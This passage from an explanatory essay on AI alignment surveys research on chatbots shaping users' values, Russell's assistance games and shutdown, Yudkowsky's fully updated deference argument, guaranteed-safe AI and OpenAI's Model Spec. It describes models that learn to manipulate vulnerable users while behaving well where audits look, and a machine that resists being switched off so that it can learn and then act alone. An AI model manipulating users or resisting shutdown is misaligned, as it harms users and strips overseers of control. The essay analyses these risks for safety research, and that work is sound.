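Changing how far ahead the machine plans does not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for a simple case with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the changed person can get a higher long-run average reward, by their own standards, than the original person could by theirs, then a machine that maximises each moment's reward, as judged at that moment, will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead. The gardening reader is an example, averaging 0.8 clicks per post after the change and 0.5 before. Short-sighted planning removes this incentive but creates others. A recommender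 that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can account for the users clickbait drives away.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine knows every reward function and how its actions change them, so better inference would not remove the dilemma. They suggest that the same model could describe changing norms in a society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population.

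### Evidence from language models

Recent experiments suggest that chatbots can affect people's priorities even when instructed not to recommend anything or advocate any values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner does not want to live. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had these instructions. Others read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. On a six-point scale, those who talked to a chatbot shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal over social values than those who read the summary, mainly towards values such as achievement and power. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which nobody discussed with a chatbot.

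The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers instructed chatbots to change people's political opinions, and 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained a month later. Those opinions were about particular issues, and may change more easily than a person's general values.

Repeated contact can also make what people seek out differ from what they enjoy. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions friendlier and more personal, and others colder. At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the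 difference was 4 points. People felt sadder about parting from the friendlier versions, and this difference grew over the month. The friendlier versions also increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship in future, though the month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

A reward model trained on ratings of first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like a friendly chatbot later. A model trained on how often people return might favour friendliness even as they enjoy it less. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day study of 992 people, likewise found that several changes in how people interacted with chatbots came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalisation, although personalisation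 affected how people sought advice and shared information.

Training on users' approval can reward harmful influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behave well with the rest. A developer who checked a small random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

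Real users' ratings are consistent with this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and some people may want to be told what to do, so this does not show that Claude changed anyone's values. But it suggests that training a system to maximise such ratings would do little to discourage these conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to improve chatbots already in public use, did not train directly on thumbs-up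 ratings, partly because users often give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

### When influence is welcome

Teachers and therapists change what people want, and people often seek them out for that reason. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They object that a rule requiring every possible self to accept a change would usually mean doing nothing. Someone who hates exercise may need encouragement before they come to enjoy it, and giving their present self a veto would prevent that encouragement.

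Kanwal and Tran propose that a machine should improve people's wellbeing within limits on how it changes them. One limit is on how dissatisfied the person would be with everything that happened, looking back with their final preferences. Bob would pass this test easily once he had become a conspiracy theorist, so they add other requirements, including protection against manipulation and distorted beliefs. They present the framework as a starting point, and someone would still have to set the limits and find ways to measure these things in real people.

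With suitable data and assumptions, a causal model can estimate whether a machine changed someone's preferences, by how much compared with a stated default, and through which variables, but it cannot determine whether the change was good. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's example can seem desirable under a different story with the same mathematics. If the conspiracy theories were piano lessons that a child hated at first and later loved, the rewards could still be −100 and then +100, with the same arrows between the variables.

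A more detailed diagram could distinguish the piano lessons from the conspiracy theories by how each changes the person. It might separate influence through accurate information or practice from influence through false beliefs or flattery. A path-specific objective could then reward the machine for teaching while ignoring gains made through false beliefs or flattery. Deciding which paths to block would require another normative assumption, and the variables would have to be detailed enough to support it. For example, a recommender that showed only true stories about crime could still leave someone with a false idea of how dangerous their street is, and a diagram with a single variable for "accurate information" would count this as teaching.

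## Can a machine be proved beneficial? Russell's proposal and the alternatives

Russell's case for provably beneficial machines rests on three principles. The machine's only purpose is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour.

A machine built this way has no goal of its own to protect. It can do better by asking, waiting or accepting correction, because people have information it needs. Assistance games formalize this idea, and Russell points to several results about them, including the off-switch theorem and a proof that a machine that plays the game optimally does people no harm on average, given certain assumptions about its prior.

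The second result follows easily if the machine can always do nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0, and the machine does something else only when it expects a gain, so if its prior is accurate, people gain on average too. Suppose an action is worth 10 to nine people in ten and −50 to the tenth, and the machine cannot ask which kind of person it is serving. The average is 9 − 5 = 4, so it acts. The theorem holds, although one person in ten is much worse off. If the prior is wrong and the action harms three people in ten, the average is 7 − 15 = −8, and people lose overall.

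Russell also lists questions that the principles leave open: how a machine should weigh one person's preferences against another's, what it should do about people who want others to suffer, and how to stop it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

### What "provable" can mean

"Provable" could refer to a theorem about an idealised game, a proof that the machine will end up with the right preferences, or a guarantee about a machine somebody has built. Researchers have proved many theorems about idealised games, including the two above.

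Some proofs also show that a machine will converge on the right preferences, but only under strong assumptions. In the tea and coffee example with β = 2, each morning's choice moves the logarithm of the odds by 2 in one direction or the other. If the person really prefers tea, the average movement is 2 × (0.88 − 0.12), or about 1.5 a day towards the truth. After ten days, the odds will typically be about four million to one. The machine converges because the true preference is one of the two hypotheses, the choice model is correct and both drinks are available. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. If the prior excludes the truth, the posterior generally settles on whichever remaining hypothesis predicts behaviour best, which may be badly wrong about preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that when the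 person's planner is unknown, a machine cannot infer the missing assumptions from behaviour.

Nobody has proved that a general-purpose machine, once built, will benefit people. Such a proof would have to show that the machine's software represents uncertainty about preferences and acts on it as the theorems require, and that its assumptions about people are true. AssistanceZero, the most ambitious assistance-game system described earlier, has experimental results but no such guarantee.

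### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks the theorems about games give false comfort, because uncertainty makes a machine defer only while it has something to learn. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, sets out the argument with a machine that considers three utility functions possible. (A utility function does the same job here as a reward function.) The machine believes that people know which one is right. It is pursuing the first when its programmers reach for the off switch, and it concludes that the first must be wrong. It now gives the other two even odds. With some illustrative figures, its options are:

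| What the machine does | Worth if the second function is right | Worth if the third is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the second function | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pursues the third function | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Pursues a mixture of both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lets people switch it off and carry on without it | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoids being switched off, learns which is right, then pursues it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

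Without the last option, the machine would let people switch it off, even though they are much less capable than it is. More candidates would strengthen its reason to allow this. With ten left instead of two, a mixture might be worth only 10, so people would need to achieve only 11 to make switching off the better choice. But the last option, in which the machine keeps people away from the switch, learns what it needs to know and then proceeds without them, beats all the others. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist from the start.

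This gives people 95 instead of 60 if one of the candidates is right, but all of them could be wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with office supplies and unsure only whether they want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It asks people their favourite colour, they answer "red", and it has nothing more to learn from them. The machine asked in order to learn, but no answer could have taught it that people do not want a universe of paperclips.

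Arbital explains why programmers can't keep the machine uncertain by making it believe that it can never find out which function is right. The machine accepts being switched off only because it thinks people will then do what the right function recommends. If it thinks that, it can learn the function by watching them, and if it doesn't, it has no reason to leave matters to them. Uncertainty that nothing can resolve would not make the machine defer, because it would maximise the average of the remaining candidate functions as it would a fixed objective. By the same logic, it would resist programmers who tried to correct its prior.

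*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports an exchange in which Russell replied that the paperclip story assumes its conclusion. A machine becomes certain of something terrible only if its builders gave everything else a probability of zero, and nobody should build in such a prior. A sensible machine begins with a weak prior that rules out very little, and acts cautiously while it learns. If the prior excludes the exact truth but includes something close enough to give people 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they will probably still do far better than they could alone.

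Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning long before it is certain, once further evidence is no longer worth collecting, and then maximises the average of the remaining candidates. He expects that, for any learning rule people currently know how to write down, this average will be so far from what they value that maximising it destroys everything they care about.

The essay concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people's preferences that nothing can correct. Neither has proved his side. Russell's 99.9 per cent refers to the result for people, and no theorem establishes that a nearly correct prior leads to a nearly perfect result. Suppose a person needs ten things and every candidate function includes only the same nine. A machine with a limited budget will spend nothing on the tenth. The person may lose very little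 if the tenth is a newspaper, and everything if it is clean air. Yudkowsky's claim about every rule that people can write down is a prediction, and a prior broad enough to include clean air would avoid the failure in this example.

### Is the problem deference or the prior?

The researcher Ivan Vendrov argues that the objection conflates two problems. If the builders have included the true function among the three candidates, the machine resists being switched off because it believes it will do better than people by any of the three, and so by the true one. Switching it off would be a mistake if this belief is correct. If the belief is false, the machine is wrong about its own abilities or about the world, which would be dangerous under almost any approach to alignment. Vendrov thinks the remaining concerns are that priors can be wrong, and that builders under competitive pressure may care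 more about what a machine can do than about whether its beliefs are accurate.

Christiano accepts much of this reasoning but draws a different lesson from it. Many researchers want machines that accept correction because they expect to get the prior wrong, or think that no available data will identify people's preferences. They were hoping for a safeguard that would still work if the machine failed to learn those preferences. Fully updated deference is a good argument that uncertainty about preferences does not provide this safeguard, because a machine with a wrong prior will stop deferring when people most need it to defer. Vendrov shows that deference is unnecessary when the prior is right, but that does not help researchers who expect it to be wrong.

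Uncertainty may still be useful for a while. Christiano thinks Russell hopes that cognitive science will keep pace with AI, so that researchers always have a model of human preferences good enough for the machines that exist at the time. Christiano finds this plausible if the approach is only needed for a short period, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. A commenter on Vendrov's argument suggested having a less powerful system learn the preferences, so that people can inspect what it has inferred before any powerful machine acts on it. That would help with errors people can recognise.

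Uncertainty would produce lasting deference only if the machine believed that its reasoning about people's preferences would lead to the wrong answer even after accounting for that belief. Arbital compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, who predicts people's choices almost perfectly, tells a traveller that whichever of two cities they choose will be the fatal one. Some unusual decision theories can represent the traveller's situation, which suggests a direction for research, but the article does not offer a working design.

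### A description of the goal or a way to reach it

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, is less troubled by machines that refuse to be switched off. Parents devoted to a toddler's interests would not act on the toddler's angry wish that they were dead. Shah also doubts that a machine playing an assistance game would stop learning too early. A very powerful machine might have billions of years ahead of it. Spending a thousand years to learn one more fact about people's preferences would use at most a millionth of that time, which would be worthwhile if the fact had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of the rest.

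Shah's main criticism is that assistance games specify what people want from a machine but not how to build it. He compares them to poetry written in mathematics. The game assumes an explicit probability distribution over an enormous space of reward functions, and researchers have no good way to represent such a distribution. Today's most capable systems come from deep learning, which searches for a program that scores well on training examples. Many different programs would score equally well. Some might defer to people because they are uncertain about what people want, while others might only behave as if they were uncertain during training. Training on the rules of an assistance game does not determine which kind the search will find.

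Russell objects to the assumption that future machines must work this way. AlphaZero, for example, combines trained networks with an old-fashioned search for a goal its programmers specified. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Yudkowsky concedes that such systems pursue clear goals in games whose rules the programmers know completely, but he sees no way to extend this to the real world. Programmers can give a machine the goal of making a webcam image look a certain way, but they do not know how to give it a goal about the actual paperclips in front of the webcam. A machine whose goal concerns only the image could achieve it by putting a photograph of paperclips in front of the webcam.

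AssistanceZero supports both of them. It successfully combined networks with search, but in a simulated world where the researchers could compute the reward exactly during training.

Russell also rejects the complaint that inferring preferences only moves the difficulty from choosing an objective to choosing a rule for learning one. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but people can write a short procedure that finds it and prove the procedure correct. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. Mathematicians, however, could define a square root before they had the procedure, so they could check its answer. Part of the dispute about preferences is over what the right answer would be.

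### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether human preferences are the right target for alignment. They reject four theses common in alignment research, which they collectively call "preferentism".

| Thesis | Main objections |
|---|---|
| People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a reward function can represent | People have limited time, memory and attention, and a reward function omits the reasons and values behind their choices |
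| Rational agents, including machines, maximise expected utility | An agent can be rational without ranking every pair of options, and the theory does not say which preferences are acceptable |
| A machine that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences | Preferences depend on context, change over time and may be ones the person would reject on reflection |
| A machine that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences | No method of combining them is practical, politically acceptable and morally neutral all at once |

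Economists have a well-known argument for the second thesis, so the objection to it needs explaining. Suppose someone cannot rank a teaching job against a laboratory job. They might swap a teaching job with a £500 bonus for the laboratory job, then swap that for the same teaching job without the bonus. They would then have lost £500 through two swaps that each seemed acceptable. But they can avoid this, without deciding which job is better, by remembering what they gave up and refusing anything worse than it.

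The same two jobs show why there may be no single reward function to infer. Suppose this person picks each job half the time, and still does when teaching comes with a £500 bonus, because the two lives are so different. Between teaching with the bonus and teaching without it, they always choose the bonus. If the two original jobs were exactly equal in value, adding the bonus would make the person choose teaching over the other job.

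In the Bradley–Terry model, an even split means that the two options have equal rewards. Teaching must therefore have the same reward as the laboratory job both with and without the bonus, so the model predicts that the person will turn the bonus down half the time, when in fact they never do. Changing β or collecting more data does not fix this. One can instead represent the person with a set of reward functions, some favouring teaching and some the laboratory, and say that they prefer one option to another only if every function in the set agrees. But then there is no single true reward function for a machine to find. Philosophers call values like these incommensurable, and this argument is stronger than the familiar complaint that preferences are hard to measure.

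In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell writes that plural values are "far from impossible to handle" and gives the example of a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. This works for differences between people who each have a utility function, but not for a person who has no single utility function to add to the sum. His stronger reply to the present objection is that real moral dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, so a machine could resolve most of them the wrong way without causing a catastrophe, and that whether humanity should survive is not a dilemma. Every reward function in a set can still rank some outcomes as terrible, but a machine could then prove only something weaker, for instance that it never chooses an option that every function in the set ranks below another.

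Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines follow norms suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good accountant follows professional standards that people with very different values can accept, rather than doing whatever a client prefers or whatever would best satisfy humanity's preferences. If a user asks an assistant for a hundred fake restaurant reviews, a machine that matched the user's preferences would write them, but one that followed the norms of its role could refuse without first adding up the interests of diners and restaurant owners.

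This makes the machine's task easier in one respect. People state norms openly, argue about them and object when someone breaks them, so there is more direct evidence about what accountants should do than about what a particular client deeply wants. But a machine still has to interpret the norms in cases nobody discussed, by inferring what people meant. Negotiation also needs rules about who takes part and what happens when they disagree, and those with more power may get the norms that suit them. If the norms are bad, a proof that a machine follows them would not show that the machine is beneficial.

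### Guarantees about harm

Another way to get a guarantee is to prove that a machine will avoid specified harms, whatever else it does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, to which Russell and Zhi-Xuan contributed. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the machine's actions affect the world. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the machine satisfies the specification. The proof may show only that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below some limit, such as one in a million.

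This approach is attractive because a specification can be much simpler than a person's preferences. A kitchen robot can avoid scalding someone without knowing whether they prefer tea or coffee. The proof is about what the robot does, so its safety does not depend on its motives.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study what to do when nobody knows the right world model. They keep a posterior over many hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if this could be too high. Averaging over the hypotheses is not safe enough, because the true one might be among those that currently look unlikely. Their bound rests on the fact that evidence seldom counts very heavily against the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment,

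posterior of the true hypothesis ≥ δ × its prior

The true probability of harm is therefore no higher than the highest probability given by any hypothesis that passes this threshold.

Suppose a robot is about to serve a guest a cake with nuts. It has three hypotheses, and its builders are confident that the true one had a prior of at least 0.1.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability that the cake causes harm |
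|---|---|---|
| No allergy | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Mild allergy | 0.045 | 0.3 |
| Severe allergy | 0.005 | 0.9 |

The average probability of harm is about 1.9 per cent, so a robot that accepted risks of up to 5 per cent would serve the cake. For a bound that holds with 90 per cent confidence, δ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The severe allergy falls below the threshold but the mild one does not, so the bound is 30 per cent and the robot does not serve the cake. For 99 per cent confidence, the threshold is 0.001, so the severe allergy also counts and the bound is 90 per cent. The robot can lower the bound by gathering evidence, most simply by asking the guest.

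This caution has a firmer basis than the worst-case planning in Lavaland, because a theorem determines which hypotheses the robot may ignore. But the theorem requires the true hypothesis to have a positive prior, and applying it requires a lower limit on that prior. If the builders never thought of allergies, the cake may count as safe under every hypothesis on the list, and therefore under the bound. The calculation is also impractical for large numbers of hypotheses, so a real system would have to approximate it.

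Both approaches also depend on how someone defines harm. The example defines it as an allergic reaction, so the guarantee would still hold if a guest were wronged by being served an ingredient their religion forbids. Builders can write a longer specification or have a system learn one from people's judgements. Learning one brings back the problems of inferring preferences, though people agree more about injuries than about what makes a good life. Manipulation is harder to specify because the same mathematics can describe both harmful and welcome influence, as in Bob's case.

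Critics also doubt that proofs can establish much about the physical world. A proof covers only the world model, which may leave things out. Engineers have proved encryption methods secure under stated assumptions, but attackers have still recovered the keys by measuring how much electricity a chip used. A proof that a kitchen robot never moves a hot pan near a child depends on assumptions about whether its camera recognises children, how its joints wear and what the child does next. The required model barely exists for some of the gravest dangers. Proving a new molecule harmless would take a model of the human body far more detailed than biologists have. More powerful software for finding proofs does not remove this difficulty, because the doubt is about whether the premises are true.

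Defenders reply that a world model can be useful without being exact. It can give ranges instead of single predictions, and engineers can monitor the machine and switch to a simpler, safer controller when events fall outside those ranges. They can also start with narrow tasks, where the physics is well understood. This reply is persuasive for a machine that controls a furnace, but a general assistant affects the world mainly through what people do after talking to it, so its world model would have to include a model of people.

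### Russell's remarks in October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information (*Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*). According to a summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he also regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014 because it leads people to think that the solution is a perfectly aligned machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that engineers can align a machine once and then leave it to work by itself.

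These remarks are consistent with provably beneficial AI and follow from Russell's second principle, that the machine is initially uncertain about people's preferences. A machine that learned its objective and then treated it as final would be back in the standard model, with the objective written by a learning algorithm instead of a programmer. Russell's theorems require the machine to take account of its uncertainty about people's preferences, and were never meant to require that it know them.

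His point about alignment being a continuing process also bears on fully updated deference. People's circumstances and tastes keep changing, so a machine may never have learned all it can. That gives it a lasting reason to pay attention to people, but it is less clear that it gives it a lasting reason to obey them. In Yudkowsky's argument, the machine can keep learning after it has taken control of the switch, and it defers only if deferring teaches it more or leads to better decisions. The remarks also make the dispute about priors more pressing. If perfect alignment is out of reach, every machine will be wrong about something, and it matters whether the machine still considers the right answer possible or its prior has ruled that answer out.

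Russell wants governments to certify AI models before companies may release them, and InternetUA reports that he prefers this to a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. He compares models to airliners, which may not carry passengers without long testing and a safety certificate. The theorems about assistance games do not yet apply to the built systems that regulators would certify. Regulators would have to rely largely on testing, as they do with aircraft, which would give them evidence of safety but not a proof.

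### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The update makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's description of this as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what matters to people, and conversations, memories and other context are further evidence of their intentions and preferences. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

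Much of this fits Jeon and colleagues' formula, which treats an instruction as a choice among all the things a person could have said. "Ordinarily the clearest signal" would then mean that instructions have a higher β than other kinds of evidence. But an instruction also has authority under the Model Spec, while in the formula it is only evidence, and enough evidence on the other side can outweigh it.

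Suppose a user asks an assistant to send an angry email, and the assistant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they will regret it. Sending it is worth 1 if they won't regret it and −2 if they will, so its expected value is 0.3 − 1.4 = −1.1. The assistant warns them, and they tell it to go ahead. Suppose users who wouldn't regret the email always confirm, and users who would regret it confirm half the time. The probability of regret then falls to 0.35/0.65, or 54 per cent, and sending is still worth about −0.6. A machine that maximises the user's expected reward would refuse to send it.

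The Model Spec leads to a different result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might feel on reflection, and mention it where appropriate, but it should not treat its prediction of what they may eventually decide as a decision they have made. So the assistant warns the user and then sends the email. By the assistant's own estimate, the user will probably regret this. But the rule protects users from an assistant whose estimates are wrong, which is the case that worries critics of assistance games.

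OpenAI's position contrasts even more sharply with Russell's first principle. In *our approach to the model spec*, an earlier explanation of the Model Spec, the company says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI argues that it would otherwise have to decide moral questions for everyone by training models to obey only the instructions it approved of. The updated Model Spec also requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. As in the proposals that give shutdown absolute priority, this requirement does not depend on uncertainty about human preferences, so it would still apply to a machine that had learned all it could about them.

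The Model Spec resembles the role-based norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend because it describes what a good assistant does and refers to social and professional norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted the people affected to negotiate those norms, but Newsroom America reports that OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits within which developers and users give directions.

The Model Spec contains no prior, no choice model and no theorem. OpenAI trains its models to follow it, and the result depends on how they generalise from training. Mowshowitz complains that several principles would support the same answers to many of the new examples, so a model cannot learn from them what to do in hard cases. Such examples are as uninformative as the choice of tea when the coffee machine was broken. The angry email would be a better example, because maximising the user's expected reward and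 respecting their decision lead to different answers. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".
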